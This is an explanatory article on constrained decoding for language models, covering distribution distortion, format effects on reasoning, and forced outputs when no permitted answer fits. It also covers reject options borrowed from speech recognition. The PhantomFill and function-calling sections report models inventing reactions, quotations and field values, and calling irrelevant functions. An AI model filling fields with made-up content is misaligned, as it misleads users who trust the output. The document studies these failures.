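*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one permitted output and repeatedly proposes a changed version. The rule for accepting or rejecting each proposal brings the results closer to the model's own distribution. Every intermediate result is permitted, so a developer can stop after a few rounds and tolerate some remaining distortion.

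*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) compared several such approaches. Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS) records dead ends, as ASAp does, and adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS) discards unpromising candidates early. Both still do extra sampling while the user waits. P-GCD, from 2026, instead pairs the language model with a simpler model of its outputs, for which software can calculate the exact chance of satisfying the grammar. But the simpler model has to imitate the language model well.

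Özgü and colleagues propose a lighter method called SHIM, which learns the correction in advance. The language model generates 1,000 texts for a grammar, and SHIM records the state of the parser and lexer at each step, the next token, and whether the finished text was valid. It then trains a small statistical model on these records to predict c. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. The ordinary mask still excludes invalid tokens, so every finished output is guaranteed to be permitted even if the prediction is poor.

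They measured the remaining distortion on 14 grammars for formulas over four-bit numbers, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. (The two-command example above has a divergence of about 1.8.) With masking, the divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.522. SHIM's simplest version with access to the parser had a lower divergence than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars, in one case 0.033 instead of 0.382. It took an average of 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking, probably because it avoided some of the long detours that masking causes. ASAp took 16.6 seconds and was further from the target than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, although it had only 100 outputs per grammar to learn from. *The Parser Already Knows* reports that, on a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output and SHIM needed 3 to 4 seconds.

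SHIM makes the correction fast enough for ordinary use, but the evidence for it is narrow. The formula tests all used one model with 7 billion parameters. The SQL tests covered four queries, and masking had the lowest divergence on one of them. The tests measured how closely the outputs followed the model's distribution, not whether they were correct, and ASAp's results show that the two can differ.

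### Does a fixed format make models reason worse?

Language models often do better on multi-step problems if they write out their reasoning before the answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether format requirements interfere with this. They gave five models three reasoning tasks (school maths problems, tracking objects through a series of swaps, and joining the last letters of several words) and four classification tasks, one of which was to pick a diagnosis from 49 diseases. The models answered in free text, in a format requested in the prompt, or in JSON mode, which does not enforce a schema. In a further condition, the models answered in free text and then converted their answers to the required format, and their scores were nearly the same as with free text alone.

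| Task | Model | Free text (% correct) | JSON requested in prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last letters | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Maths problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Maths problems | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Maths problems | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
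| Diagnosis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Diagnosis | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Diagnosis | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions hurt reasoning, and that stricter ones generally hurt more. They also found that restrictions can help with classification, probably because they rule out answers outside the allowed list.

The order of the output fields explains the worst results more simply than the restriction itself does. On the last-letters task, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to give an answer before writing any reasoning. JSON mode allows the fields in any order, but a schema can put the reasoning first. The same researchers also tested a newer model, GPT-4o mini, with an enforced schema. It scored 91.7% on maths problems (94.6% in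 free text), 81.8% on the swaps (82.9%) and 86.1% on the last letters (83.1%). Free-text scores varied by about 4 to 6 points with the wording of the prompt, so these differences may be noise.

Many of the other losses came from instructions in the prompt, without constrained decoding. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87% of the maths problems when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 23% when it also specified the fields. About 60% of the responses in the second case failed to parse, a kind of failure that constrained decoding prevents. Parsing failures don't explain all of the losses, though, since Llama's score on the last letters task fell from 70.1% to 28.0% when the prompt requested JSON, even though almost all of its responses could be parsed.

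In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the study's conclusion on behalf of .txt, a company that makes structured generation tools. According to *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, an independent re-examination, he objected that the Llama results relied on poor prompts, unfair comparisons and a language model to extract the answers. The re-examination calls his rebuttal very compelling but still finds that structured outputs can reduce performance.

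Figures in the original study support the objection about extraction. Tam and colleagues had a second language model pick out the final answer from each response. GPT-3.5 Turbo's free-text maths responses scored 75.5% with this method, but 43.7% when a simple program looked for the words "The final answer is" and a number. The 43.7% is lower than the 49.3% for JSON requested in the prompt. A developer who gives up the format therefore needs another reliable way to read the answer, or will lose much of the benefit of free text.

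### Leaving room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why some grammars limit reasoning. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute for each token. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to work out its answer in the computation for a single token. Under standard assumptions about the precision of its arithmetic, it can then solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve.

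One problem probably outside this class is deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. No model with a fixed number of layers can solve this in a single step for networks of every size, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. This limit no longer applies if the model can write intermediate steps, because each step can build on the last. The result concerns inputs that grow indefinitely, so it can't be used to predict how many points a model will lose on school maths. It also doesn't apply to a model that has written out its reasoning before the grammar takes effect.

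Banerjee and colleagues address this by extending the grammar so that the model can reason first and the original grammar applies only to the final answer. Their decoding method, CRANE, lets the model write freely and switches the mask on when the model begins a formal expression. In one example, the model had to write a formula for the price of renting a vehicle when some hours are free. Ordinary constrained decoding produced a valid formula that gave the wrong price. Unconstrained generation got the logic right but the syntax wrong, and CRANE got both right. On tests of symbolic maths and logic, Banerjee and colleagues report gains of up to 10 percentage points over both constrained and unconstrained generation.

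A schema can achieve much the same by putting a free-text "reasoning" field before the answer field. For the home controller, this would help with a request such as "Turn the heating off unless someone is coming back before six." Because the reasoning is free text, the program should read only the command and never pass the reasoning to another system.

### When constraints make code worse

A grammar can also lower quality by excluding good answers. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues studied this in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (June 2026). They use "alignment" to mean the overlap between what the model tends to write, what the programming language accepts and what the constraint permits. They had six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters solve standard programming problems in TypeScript, a language whose compiler checks that values have the right types, with and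 without an existing constraint. The models wrote about 104,000 programs in total.

Unconstrained generation solved more problems in every comparison except two, where the difference was not statistically significant. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The share of its programs that compiled also fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some generations ran out of time or tokens. At higher randomness settings, the constraint helped weaker models write code that compiled, but it did not help them solve more problems.

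This happened because the constraint was incomplete and blocked valid programs. It did not support several common features of TypeScript, such as calling a function that the program defines further down. Without the constraint, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled. The constraint would have rejected 982 of them, or 23%. In one of these, the model called a function named isPalindrome before defining it. With the constraint on, the model wrote "is", the mask blocked the rest of the name, and the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it reached the limit.

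Biagiola and colleagues then tried to adapt the models to the constraint by rewarding them for programs that satisfied it. After this training, Qwen's score with the constraint rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. The smallest model scored about the same with and without the constraint, but this was partly because its unconstrained score had fallen. The training problems came from the same sets as the test problems, so gains on new problems may be smaller.

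In a further experiment, the researchers used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a complete grammar. They then removed single features that weren't needed to express a right answer, such as the optional space before an equals sign, which doesn't change the file's meaning. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference file.

| Constraint | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
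|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |

The complete grammar greatly helped the smallest model but made no difference to the largest, which rarely made syntax errors. Forbidding one space severely hurt the largest model's performance, and most of its attempts timed out. The ban pushed the model away from how it normally writes TOML, much as the name SECURE_DOOR does in the home controller. Forbidding comments had no effect. Whether a missing feature matters therefore depends on how often the model would use it, not on how important it looks to the person writing the grammar.

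### What to measure before adding a constraint

A safety engineer should run the same model with and without the constraint on realistic requests with known answers, and count correct answers, not just valid ones. The engineer should also count valid but wrong outputs separately from timeouts, because software can detect a timeout and do nothing. In Biagiola and colleagues' test of Qwen-2.5-32B, 98.1% of the unconstrained programs compiled and 82.3% were correct. Assuming every correct program compiled, 15.8% compiled but were wrong, compared with 18.6% under the constraint, so the constraint increased the errors that a compiler cannot catch.

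The count should also separate errors by the harm they cause. Turning on the heating by mistake wastes some gas, but unlocking the door by mistake could let in a burglar. Measuring rare errors takes many tests. If a home controller handles 300 test requests without a wrongful unlock, the true rate of wrongful unlocks could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

An engineer can find many gaps in a grammar without running the constraint. The model answers without it, a person or a test program picks out the right answers, and a parser checks how many of them the grammar would accept. If most of the rejected answers use LOCK_DOOR, the engineer can change the grammar's SECURE_DOOR to match. When the list of allowed commands is short, it's also worth computing the probability of each whole command and comparing it with how often the model picks that command under the mask. A large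 difference, such as 9% and 90%, means the mask is distorting the choice.

For requests that take several steps to work out, the tests should include a version in which the model can reason before the constraint applies. All of these measurements hold only for the model, prompt and grammar tested. Forbidding one space lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 1.6 percentage points and the 80-billion-parameter model's by more than 60, so engineers should repeat the tests when they switch to a more capable model.

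## What happens when no permitted output fits the input?

A resident types "Did I lock the door?" to the home controller. A right response would be "yes", "no" or "I can't tell", but none of the four commands means any of these. The question is an out-of-grammar input, one for which no permitted output is a right response. Constrained decoding must still return a permitted output, so the controller issues a command that the resident didn't ask for. Such a command is a forced output, and it looks like any other valid command.

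### How a question becomes a command

This time, suppose each command is a single token. The model has read a question, so it gives most of its probability to tokens that could begin an answer in words, such as "I" or "Yes". The commands get very little. With invented numbers:

| Token | Model's probability | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|
| LOCK_DOOR | 0.012 | 0.60 |
| UNLOCK_DOOR | 0.006 | 0.30 |
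| HEAT_ON | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| HEAT_OFF | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| everything else | 0.98 | 0 |

The four commands have a combined probability of 0.02. This retained probability, the share of the model's original probability that falls on permitted outputs, is the Z that the mask divides by. Dividing by 0.02 makes each command 50 times as likely as before.

The controller responds to the question by locking the door under greedy decoding, but under sampling it unlocks the door three times out of ten. The mask keeps the two-to-one ratio between locking and unlocking, but that ratio is weak evidence of what the resident wants. It may come only from the word "lock" in the question. If the resident had asked "Did I leave the door unlocked?", the ratio might be reversed, and greedy decoding would then unlock the door every time.

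Locking the door in reply can cause harm. If the door was unlocked all afternoon and the app now displays "Door locked", the resident will probably read this as the answer to the question and not check whether anyone has been in the house. If the resident asked from the garden and left the keys inside, the controller has also locked them out.

### Why the error is hard to notice

The forced output passes every format check. The parser receives valid JSON, the validator receives a value from the enum, and the program at the lock receives a command on its list. All three compare the output only with a set of rules, not with the question. *The Constraint Tax* calls this case "wrong answer, valid schema".

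Even when a right answer exists, a model can produce valid output nearly every time and still get most of the values wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting data. All of them produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. A smaller test on 115 items from audio sources compared three models with and without an enforced schema. Enforcement raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs that passed the JSON check from 86.0% to 95.6%, but its accuracy on the values rose only from 23.7% to 27.0%.

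Renormalisation hides the other obvious sign of trouble. Compare the resident's question with a badly garbled voice message in which the controller makes out little more than "…ock the door". The model can't tell whether the speaker said "lock" or "unlock", but it has good reason to expect a command:

| Token | "Did I lock the door?" | Garbled message | Either input, after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
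| LOCK_DOOR | 0.012 | 0.588 | 0.60 |
| UNLOCK_DOOR | 0.006 | 0.294 | 0.30 |
| HEAT_ON | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| HEAT_OFF | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| everything else | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |

The retained probability is 0.02 for the question and 0.98 for the garbled message, but the masked probabilities are identical. A program that receives only the command and its masked probability therefore cannot tell whether the resident gave an unclear order or no order at all. To distinguish the two cases, software has to record the retained probability before the mask discards it.

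Even the original probabilities can look normal if software records them at the wrong place. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that a field's name influences its value because the name comes first. In the JSON version of the home controller, the schema forces the output to start with `{"command": "` whatever the input was. A command is then by far the most natural continuation, and the model might give LOCK_DOOR a probability of 0.6 even without the mask. The retained probability was low earlier, at the opening bracket, where the model would otherwise have begun a sentence.

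Some developers tell the model to produce forced outputs. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting structured data from images, includes a prompt that tells the model what to do with required fields it cannot fill. Unless the schema specifies a default, the model should fill an enum with its first value and a string with "#". A reader can recognise "#" as a placeholder, but an enum's first value, such as LOCK_DOOR in the home controller's schema, looks like a real answer.

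### Voice commands had the same problem

A speech recogniser with a grammar looks for the permitted phrase that best matches the sound, and there is always a best match, however poor. Levit, Chang and Buntschuh note in *Garbage Modeling with Decoys for a Sequential Recognition Scenario* that some callers say something else even when the system asks for a plain "yes" or "no". If the system isn't prepared for this, it is likely to mistake what they said for one of the permitted answers.

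Speech engineers use "out-of-grammar" slightly differently, to mean any wording the grammar doesn't contain. "Dial Bob" is out of grammar if the grammar has only "Call Bob", even though the correct command exists. A language model handles such variation well, but that doesn't help when none of the commands is correct.

Paek, Gandhe and colleagues measured how often people give spoken commands that are not in the grammar (*Handling Out-of-Grammar Commands in Mobile Speech Interaction Using Backoff Filler Models*, 2007). They collected recordings from 204 users of Voice Command, a Microsoft program for controlling mobile devices by voice. They excluded recordings without a command and replies to the program's own questions, leaving 5,061 utterances. The transcripts of 1,361 of these (26.9%) did not fit the grammar, even with the names in each user's address book included.

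The recogniser gave each result a confidence score, and the program's threshold for accepting a result was 45%. The percentages that Paek and colleagues report imply roughly these counts:

| | In grammar | Out of grammar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 2,939 | 552 | 3,491 |
| Below the threshold | 761 | 809 | 1,570 |

About four in ten out-of-grammar utterances therefore passed the threshold, making up 15.8% of all the utterances that passed. Most did little damage, because the recogniser still identified the right type of command for 85% of them, as with "Call Bob at mobile phone", where only the word "phone" was superfluous. It chose the wrong type for the remaining 83 or so. The number of wrong actions could have been higher, because a call to the wrong person still counts as the right type of command.

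The 26.9% figure overstates how often no permitted output was correct. About 60% of the out-of-grammar utterances contained a value that the grammar lacked, usually a name. Some of the people named weren't in the address book. Others were listed under another form of their name, such as "Richard" for "Rich", and sometimes the transcriber had misspelled a foreign name.

The clearest forced outputs came from recordings in which nobody spoke. The researchers had 288 of these, mostly from people pressing the button by accident, and the recogniser accepted 36 as commands. They cite an older study of Project54, a voice system in police patrol cars, which found that 15% of commands failed. Human error caused 63% of the failures, and 54% of those errors were extra words that the grammar didn't contain, so extra words caused about 5% of all commands to fail.

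These recognisers could reject a poor match, and some grammars also included a filler model to absorb speech that matched no command. A home controller whose decoding is constrained to four commands has neither safeguard, so it turns every out-of-grammar input into one of the four.

### Function calling with no relevant function

OpenAI warns developers in its documentation that the model will always try to follow the schema, so it may invent values if the input has nothing to do with the schema. The same risk arises in function calling when none of the available functions suits the request.

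*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, when the only available function calculates body mass index from a weight in kilograms and a height in metres. The right response is to call no function. If the decoder had to produce a call, the model would probably enter 5 for the height and might enter 10 for the weight. Both are valid numbers, so the function would run and return 10 / 5² = 0.4, while the triangle's area is 25 square metres.

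Models call irrelevant functions even when nothing forces them to. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports results on the part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, where every function is irrelevant. The models could decline by replying in plain text, which counted as correct. Leading models still made a call in 19.8% of cases on average, and the error rate for open models reached 37.5%.

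Models are much more likely to start calling an irrelevant function when its parameters fit the request. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,050 cases in which the only available function has the right parameters but the wrong purpose. In one, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the function checks sales of Nintendo Switch games by title and region. The researchers left the decoder unconstrained and measured how often the most probable next token was the one that opens a function call. For five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, this happened in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases. When the researchers paired questions with functions at random, the rate was at most 0.16%.

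Adding up to four more parameters whose values the question also supplied raised the rate to as much as 90.4%. Replacing one parameter with another that the question didn't mention lowered it by 58% for one model and 83% for another. The models apparently rely on whether a request's details fit the available fields, and often don't check what the function does. The models' step-by-step reasoning mode, which was off in the main tests, might reduce the error.

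Requests that resemble a permitted command but don't match one matter most to a safety engineer, because users rarely ask a home controller about unrelated subjects such as geometry but do ask it to lock the car or turn off the oven. In such cases the model may already favour a wrong command, so a high retained probability doesn't prove that a permitted output fits. The rates at which unconstrained models call irrelevant functions are also a lower limit on the rates under a grammar that permits only function calls. If a model calls an irrelevant function in 40% of cases when it is free to decline, it will do so in 100% of them under such a grammar.

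Two studies constrained the decoder but included "None" in the list, so the model could still decline. Both used MetaTool, a benchmark in which the model chooses from a list of tools and some requests have no suitable tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results. With the constraint, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on requests without a suitable tool fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B's barely changed, from 78.3% to 78.4%. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 43.6% to 72.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 53.5% to 66.2%. The researchers suggest that the constraint pushed Qwen2.5-3B towards naming a tool, but that can't fully account for the results of the other three models, whose accuracy didn't fall.

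Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three Qwen3 models 200 user requests in English or Korean. Each request appeared twice, once with a suitable tool among the ten on offer and once without. The models answered either freely, in up to 256 tokens, or under a constraint that allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

| Model | Language | Declined correctly, free (%) | Declined correctly, constrained (%) | Right tool, free (%) | Right tool, constrained (%) |
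|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 65.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Korean | 64.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | 77.0 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 73.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Korean | 58.2 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 68.7 |

The constraint helped every model find the right tool when one was available, but in four of the six rows it made the model clearly worse at declining requests that no tool fit. Averaging over both kinds of request hides this decline, because the average rises by 7.7 points.

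A third condition, in which the models could write anything but had to stop at the end of the first line, helps to explain the mixed results. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the rate at which it correctly declined by 20.0 points, and adding the list of names raised it again by 19.5. Lee examined 698 cases in which the list had turned a wrong answer into a correct decision to decline. In 545 of them, the model's output without the list had contained no readable answer. A constraint can therefore appear to improve a model's judgement by making its answers readable, which may also be why the two Llama models improved in the other study.

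An exploratory analysis of the same data supports the link between retained probability and accuracy. The share of the model's first-token probability that the mask removed strongly predicted the loss in accuracy when it exceeded about 48%, but did not predict it below that point.

All three models are small and received the prompts as raw text rather than in the chat format they were trained for, so the results may not apply to the large models behind commercial services. But they show that a model can decline less often under a constraint even when "None" is on the list. Without "None", the model would have to pick an unsuitable tool whenever no suitable one exists.

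### Questions that a database cannot answer

*LatentRefusal* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of question that are difficult for systems that translate questions into database queries. An ambiguous question has several valid interpretations, while an unanswerable one needs data that the database doesn't hold. Suppose the home controller records the gas used each day, in cubic metres, and the resident asks "How much did heating cost me in March?" The database contains no prices, but a query that adds up the gas for March still runs without an error. The app shows the result, "96", and the resident reads it as £96, a believable heating bill.

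*Never the Number* (2026) describes this failure from experience with a system of this kind. A query on a plausible but wrong column can return a number of about the right size, which the user cannot tell from a correct answer.

A grammar can make the error harder to detect. An unconstrained model might invent a column called heating_cost, and the database would reject the query. If the grammar permits only real column names, the model has to choose one of them, and the query runs. The TypeScript model made the same kind of substitution when it could not write isPalindrome and wrote isNaN instead.

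Error rates for unanswerable questions are hard to find for cases when a grammar constrains the output. *Query Carefully* (2025) used prompts instead. It presents 80 questions about a biomedical database that have no proper answer, in eight categories, including questions outside the database's subject and several types of ambiguity. Llama 3.3 70B was given explicit rules and examples for recognising such questions. Without them, models tend to write a working query anyway, and users may take the result as correct. In medicine, a wrong count of patients or genes could go straight into a research paper.

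### Texts that lack the requested facts

When a model extracts data from a document, it may leave out a fact that the document contains, which *ExtractBench* (2026) calls an omission, or supply one that the document lacks, which it calls a hallucination. A model that can skip a field can avoid hallucinating a value for it. OpenAI's service doesn't allow skipping, because every field in an enforced schema must be required, but the developer can explicitly permit the value null.

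In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what models do with fields they cannot fill. In one set of inputs, the model had to describe how people were reacting to a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, without seeing the text of any reply. Usman asked for the answer in free text, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null in each field, and in JSON with required fields and neither option. In these three conditions, the prompt requested the format but nothing enforced it. He then tested five open models with real constrained decoding. Nearly every cell in the paper's table covers 40 trials.

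| Model | Free text: invented (%) | JSON with a way to decline (%) | JSON with required fields (%) | Constrained decoding, required fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
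| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The format had the clearest effect on GPT-5.5. Its free-text answers almost always noted that there were no replies to judge from, but it invented a reaction every time the fields were required. Haiku's rate was 0% because it broke the format in all 40 trials and output a prose explanation of why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. An enforced grammar would have blocked those explanations.

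The results with constrained decoding are weaker evidence than they look, because the five open models invented reactions in 82% to 100% of trials even in free text, so the constraint could hardly raise the rate. The study did not test GPT-5.5, the model that changed most with the format, under an enforced grammar. The five open models also almost never abstained when they could. When the grammar let them answer "insufficient evidence", none did so for the overall sentiment in about 200 trials.

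The models invented quotations from replies they had never seen, although calling the reaction "positive" could be called a guess rather than an invention, since 12,400 likes are some evidence of approval. The type of field made a difference in a second set of inputs, which were support tickets for phone calls that no one had transcribed. In all 20 trials, GPT-5.5 filled in the required enum for the customer's mood, typically with "frustrated", but wrote in the free-text field for a customer quotation that no quote was available. The enum had no option for saying that the information was missing. When the ticket included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

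Instructions did not reliably help. Usman told six models not to infer any sentiment and to state that the data was missing. In free text, this reduced invented reactions from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, although he ran only ten trials per model. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer similarly reports that GPT-5.2 filled in an invoice from empty input despite an instruction to leave the fields at their default values. The developer saw this in OpenAI's web interface but could not reproduce it through the API, so the report is only an anecdote.

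### Is a forced output harmless if the list is short?

A developer might reply that forced outputs don't matter much when the permitted set is small. A developer who has approved all four of the home controller's possible actions, for example, might see no reason to worry about any of them.

The reply confuses approving a command with approving it for every input. A developer puts UNLOCK_DOOR on the list because residents sometimes need to get in, not because unlocking the door is a good response to a question about it. Constrained decoding guarantees that the output y belongs to the permitted set L. For forced outputs to be harmless, a stronger condition must hold:

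for every input x and every y in L, returning y in response to x is acceptable

If a decorative lamp can turn red, green or blue, any colour is an acceptable response to any input, and at worst the owner is puzzled. The home controller has no command that is safe in every situation. UNLOCK_DOOR can let in a burglar, and LOCK_DOOR can shut a child out in the cold. HEAT_OFF can let the pipes freeze while the family is away in winter. HEAT_ON is the mildest of the four, but it could make a baby's bedroom dangerously hot during a heatwave.

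The number of permitted outputs doesn't directly determine whether one of them fits the input. A controller whose only command is LOCK_DOOR would lock the door whenever anyone said anything to it. A choice between two values can also lead to a serious error. Suppose a hospital's software must record whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, but the field permits only "yes" and "no", and the patient's notes don't mention allergies. Recording "no" could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that kills the patient, while recording "yes" could deny the patient the best treatment.

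Shortening the list can create more forced outputs. If the developer removes UNLOCK_DOOR, the controller is safer because it can no longer open the door to a burglar. But it also no longer has a right response to "Let me in", and the most likely forced output is probably LOCK_DOOR. For the question "Did I lock the door?", the retained probability falls from 0.02 to 0.014, and the chance of LOCK_DOOR rises from 60% to about 86%.

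A response that is acceptable once may not be acceptable every day. If residents ask the controller ten questions a day about the door and it samples from the masked probabilities above, it will unlock the door about three times a day.

The advantage of a short list is that a person can check it. For each command, the developer can ask what would happen if the controller issued it at the worst possible moment, which takes about an hour for four commands. Nobody could do this for the 74,719 American diagnosis codes, almost any of which would be harmful in the wrong patient's record.

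## How can a restricted system be given a way to decline?

The home controller answers "Did I lock the door?" with a command because its permitted set contains nothing else. A developer can fix this by adding a reject option, which is any way for a system to decline to choose among its ordinary outputs. The option can be an extra entry in the permitted set or a separate channel that the grammar doesn't cover. Speech engineers worked on this problem years before language models could follow a schema, and one of their designs increased the number of wrong actions.

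### Filler models

Voice Command, Microsoft's program for mobile devices, could use a filler model that looped over individual speech sounds. The model could therefore absorb a stray word or a whole sentence that matched no command. Paek and colleagues used this model to build a second, looser grammar for commands that the ordinary grammar missed.

A looser grammar kept only the parts of each ordinary rule that carry the meaning: the keyword, such as "call", and the slot, such as a name from the address book. It dropped the connecting words and allowed filler before and after what remained. The ordinary grammar had no "phone", so in "call Britney Porter on mobile phone" the filler could absorb the extra word. The recogniser tried the ordinary grammar first and used the looser one only if it found no match or its confidence was below the program's threshold.

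Some of the looser rules contained only a keyword or only a slot, so the program could ask about the part it had missed. If a user said "Telephone Bob" and the grammar had only "call" and "show", the program could offer to call Bob or show his details.

Paek and colleagues tested the two grammars together on their 1,361 out-of-grammar utterances. The percentages they report imply roughly these counts:

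| | Ordinary grammar only | With the looser grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right type of command | 469 | 690 |
| Accepted, wrong type of command | 83 | 183 |
| Rejected | 809 | 488 |

The looser grammar recovered about 220 commands but more than doubled the number of wrong commands. Paek and colleagues call this a small increase in misunderstandings, because the share of accepted commands that were of the right type fell only from 85% to 79%. In a narrower test on 138 out-of-grammar requests to call or look up a contact, the recogniser got both the command and the name right in 70.3% of cases, up from 54.4%, a 35% reduction in errors.

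A more worrying result is that, of the 288 recordings in which nobody spoke, the number accepted as commands rose from 36 to 115. Paek and colleagues suggest that users lock their devices to avoid pressing the button by accident, and they expect users to forgive such errors. That may be reasonable for a phone that opens the wrong contact, but not for a controller that might unlock the front door.

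Wrong actions increased because Voice Command still acted when a match relied on filler, since the filler was meant to rescue commands. The same filler works as a reject option if the program does nothing whenever the best match contains it.

### Decoys

A general filler matches all speech moderately well, so a command that sounds much like what the user said can match better. Levit and colleagues therefore added decoys, which are whole phrases that sound like permitted ones but mean something else. If a user says something outside the grammar, a decoy may match it better than any permitted phrase.

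The researchers tested decoys on a system with two recognisers. A small, fast one had a grammar of 1,081 names from an address book, and a slower one had a grammar of about 68,000 company names. The system had to decide whether to accept the fast recogniser's answer or consult the slow one. To find decoys, the researchers had text-to-speech programs read every name in the address book in four voices. They ran the recordings through the slow recogniser, which could return only company names, and kept its five best guesses for each recording. They added the resulting 2,617 decoys to the fast recogniser's grammar.

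The test set contained 570 recordings, half of them personal names and half company names. When about half of the recordings went on to the slow recogniser, the decoys reduced the error rate by almost 18%. Adding a general filler model brought the reduction to almost 20%. Using 2,600 randomly picked company names as decoys worked much less well. The fast recogniser took about 5% longer with the decoys.

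These error rates count a wrong answer as 0.7 of a missing one. For a lock, a wrong answer should count for more than a missing one, because a resident can repeat a request that the controller ignored but can't undo a burglary. The percentages therefore don't apply to the home controller, but a developer could still use decoys by adding LOCK_CAR and OVEN_OFF to its list of commands. The program would respond to either by explaining that it can't do that. A request to lock the car would then have a better match than LOCK_DOOR. Levit and colleagues tested decoys only on speech, so a developer would have to check that they also work for a language model.

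### Rejecting speech on a phone or watch

In *Garbage Modeling for On-device Speech Recognition*, Van Gysel, Velikovich and colleagues compared three ways for a Google recogniser to reject speech outside a long list of phrases. One list held about 70,000 frequent voice searches, and another about 67,000 requests that a watch can carry out offline, such as "Set an alarm". The methods differ in how they handle a sentence that starts like a permitted one, such as "what is the time in Madrid?" when only "what is the time?" is on the list.

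The simplest method gives the recogniser two separate paths, one through the permitted phrases and one through a filler model. An interpretation has to stay on one path throughout, so for "what is the time in Madrid", the filler has to match "what is the time" as well as "in Madrid". The prefix method lets an interpretation switch to the filler after any word. The recogniser can then match "what is the time" to the permitted phrase and "in Madrid" to the filler, and it rejects any utterance whose best match contains filler. The whitelist method transcribes the speech with an ordinary statistical language model and no filler, then rejects the transcript if it isn't on the list of permitted phrases.

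The prefix and whitelist methods did about equally well on 22,000 recordings from phones and 12,000 from watches, and the two-path method did clearly worse. The whitelist method's model for the watch took up 2 megabytes, compared with 15 to 19 for the prefix method's.

The researchers also simulated a system that sends every rejected recording to a server. The prefix method accepted 14.6% of the phone recordings and 16.7% of the watch recordings, and the overall word error rate hardly changed. But even a good reject option lets many wrong outputs through. Of the sentences the method accepted, 12% were wrong on phones and about 18% on watches. Since the method can return only phrases on the list, these errors were permitted phrases that didn't match what the user had said.

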